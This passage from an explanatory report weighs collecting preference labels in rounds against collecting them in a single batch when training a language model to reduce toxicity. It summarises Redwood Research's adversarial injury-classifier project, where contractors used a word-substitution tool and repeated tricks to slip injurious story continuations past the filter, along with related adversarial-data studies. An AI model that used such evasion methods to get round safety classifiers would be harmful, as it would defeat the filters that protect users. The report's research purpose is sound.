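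However, the weekly data consisted of 22,000 comparisons about helpfulness, with none from attempts to provoke harmful replies. Almost all the harmlessness labels were for replies from the initial model, and at an earlier stage they led many policies to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. The crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful reply at each turn, to see how badly a conversation could go, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a hostile user. Bai and colleagues recommend asking crowdworkers to choose the better reply instead. A detoxification project could do this in its second round, when evasive replies are likely to have become common enough for labellers to mark them down.

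### Redwood's search for missed injuries

The closest real case to repeated labelling for detoxification is a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted a model to continue stories without adding injuries. The model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier with 304 million weights rejected any continuation that seemed to introduce an injury at least as bad as a bruise or cut. The researchers used the classifier only as a filter and did not train the story-writing model against it, so the project shows how rounds of labelling affect a classifier, but not how they affect a policy trained against one.

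They began with a large labelled set, then added examples that the classifier had wrongly accepted, along with harmless near misses.

| Source of training examples | Labelled examples | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with machine-written continuations | 166,210 | 10% |
| Examples that contractors wrote to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| Machine paraphrases of those examples | 12,514 | 21% |
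| Examples that contractors rewrote with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors labelled about 207,000 more examples for validation and testing. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors could submit a text once the classifier gave it less than a 5% chance of containing an injury.

After the three rounds, contractors took about twice as long to find an example the classifier missed. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The researchers removed an ordinary example for each extra one they added, so the improvement didn't come from a larger training set.

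The three rounds made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In a test of 100,033 random continuations, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of these both before and after the rounds. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the error rate.

The low error rate depended on a strict threshold. The final classifier rejected any text with more than a 0.18% estimated chance of describing an injury, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. Raters still liked the filtered text about as much as unfiltered text, since the system could draw another sample after each rejection. The same threshold would work badly as a yes/no reward, because training would push the policy away from the harmless text that the classifier rejects.

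The hard examples were also harder for people to label. Labellers disagreed on 0.4% of the random continuations and 10.2% of the test examples written to fool the classifier. A project that collects difficult cases should therefore budget for second opinions on them.

Four months after the paper, Daniel Ziegler published a much more critical assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the username dmz (2022). The project aimed for a system that never produced text containing an injury, but he wrote that "we fell well short of that target". A colleague needed about 40 minutes to construct a continuation that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier also accepted more than 99% of the held-out examples made with the tool, so it had hardly learned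 from that data. Ziegler thinks the network was too small.

In the assessment, dmz also blames the labelling process. Contractors mostly submitted borderline cases because their instructions rewarded the lowest possible score rather than the worst injury. Many found a simple trick and repeated it, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Retraining often on small batches might have stopped each trick from working and forced contractors to find others. dmz also suspects the classifier learned to recognise the style of contractors' examples, which would make it look more robust than it was. These explanations are informed guesses, because the team did not rerun the project with these changes.

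*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, an earlier project on offensive language, gives some support for repeated retraining. The latest classifier labelled only 19% of the third batch of messages safe, down from 32% in the second batch. The original classifier labelled 83% of the third batch safe, so the messages hadn't become easier to recognise. But the test messages used the same kind of attack as the training data, so this result can't rule out the problem that Ziegler describes. *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on collecting adversarial examples, advises training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial text and testing on both.

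For detoxification, the policy itself can supply the difficult examples, because its high-scoring completions show which mistakes training has actually made common.

### Updating after every 64 labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported large gains from much shorter rounds in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a language model with 9 billion weights on general requests, using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate the human choices. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their best method matched the results of 200,000 labels collected in advance. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

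Both models changed slightly after every 64 choices. For each pair of responses, the update to the policy depended on

signal = P(A preferred to B) − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive constant. If the reward model gives A a 60% chance of winning, A's signal without ε is 0.10 and B's is −0.10. With an ε of 0.02, an invented value, they become 0.12 and −0.08. Without this addition, performance collapsed partway through training. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

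The best method also chose which responses to compare, so the tenfold saving came from both fresh labels and careful selection. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the winner of every possible pair. The method then requested a label for the pair on which those predictions varied most. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also reports that adaptive selection beats random sampling when labels are scarce.

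Asghari and colleagues also tested collecting labels in rounds of 25,600, pooling all the labels and restarting from the original model each time. This did better than collecting all the labels in advance. They note that shorter rounds improve results further, but that retraining from scratch so often takes a lot of compute, so they switched to small updates.

If people supplied the labels instead of a simulator, each batch would involve a wait. With the half-hour delay in OpenAI's project and batches of 64, the waiting would total about six and a half days for 20,000 labels but only eight hours for 1,000. A small team could collect 1,000 labels in a day, though it would have little time to notice labelling mistakes before they affected the policy.

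### How to divide 1,000 labels

Suppose a project can afford 1,000 yes/no labels. It could collect them all at once or collect 250 in each of four rounds. Either way, it should save some for text from the finished policy, because labels on earlier text can't show how toxic that policy is. In this example, the project reserves 200 labels, or 50 from each round's 250.

| | One batch | Four rounds |
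|---|---|---|
| Training labels on the original model's text | 800 | 200 |
| Training labels on later policies' text | 0 | 600 |
| Labels behind the first reward model | 800 | 200 |
| Labels behind the last reward model | 800 | 800 |
| Labels on the finished policy's text | 200 | 200 |
| Policy training runs | 1 | 4 |

If 5% of the 200 final completions are toxic, the true rate is probably between 2% and 8%. In the four-round plan, the developer can also check progress before adding each new random batch to the training set by counting the toxic texts and comparing the labels with the old reward model's scores. Ziegler and colleagues reused their GPT-2 validation labels for training in this way.

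Collecting labels in rounds mainly helps find mistakes that training makes common. The insult that began in one completion in 1,000 would have only a 55% chance of appearing in a single batch of 800. If training had raised its share to 20%, the second batch of 200 in the four-round plan would contain about 40 examples.

The main risk is a poor first reward model. If 2% of completions are toxic, 200 random ones include about four toxic texts, so the project would need to select more toxic texts for the first batch. Mozes and colleagues' results with 80 balanced labels suggest that 200 could be enough, though they used up to 500 more labels to choose a version of the classifier. Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 comparisons suggests that 200 may be too few, but it concerns general preferences. If training goes well, later batches can also add little information, because nearly every text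 in them will be harmless.

Overall, the evidence for collecting labels in rounds is stronger than the evidence for a single batch, but it comes from larger label sets and from training for general helpfulness. The most direct evidence is Bai and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized datasets, and the simulations support it. The GPT-2 style experiments favour a single batch, because fresh labels brought no benefit to justify the extra work. No study has compared the two approaches for reducing toxicity with 1,000 labels in total.

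An uneven split seems a sensible compromise: 400 labels on text from the original model, and 200 each on text from the first trained policy, the second, and the finished policy. The first reward model then gets twice as many labels as in the four-round plan, and the project stops after three rounds, about where Wolf and colleagues' gains flattened. Each round should pool all the labels and restart from the original model. Labellers should also re-judge a few texts from the first round to check whether their standards have drifted.

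The project may not need every round. If labellers check 200 random completions from the first trained policy and find no toxic text that the reward model scored as acceptable, such text probably makes up less than 1.5% of the policy's output. The developer could then stop training and use the remaining labels for a larger final test.
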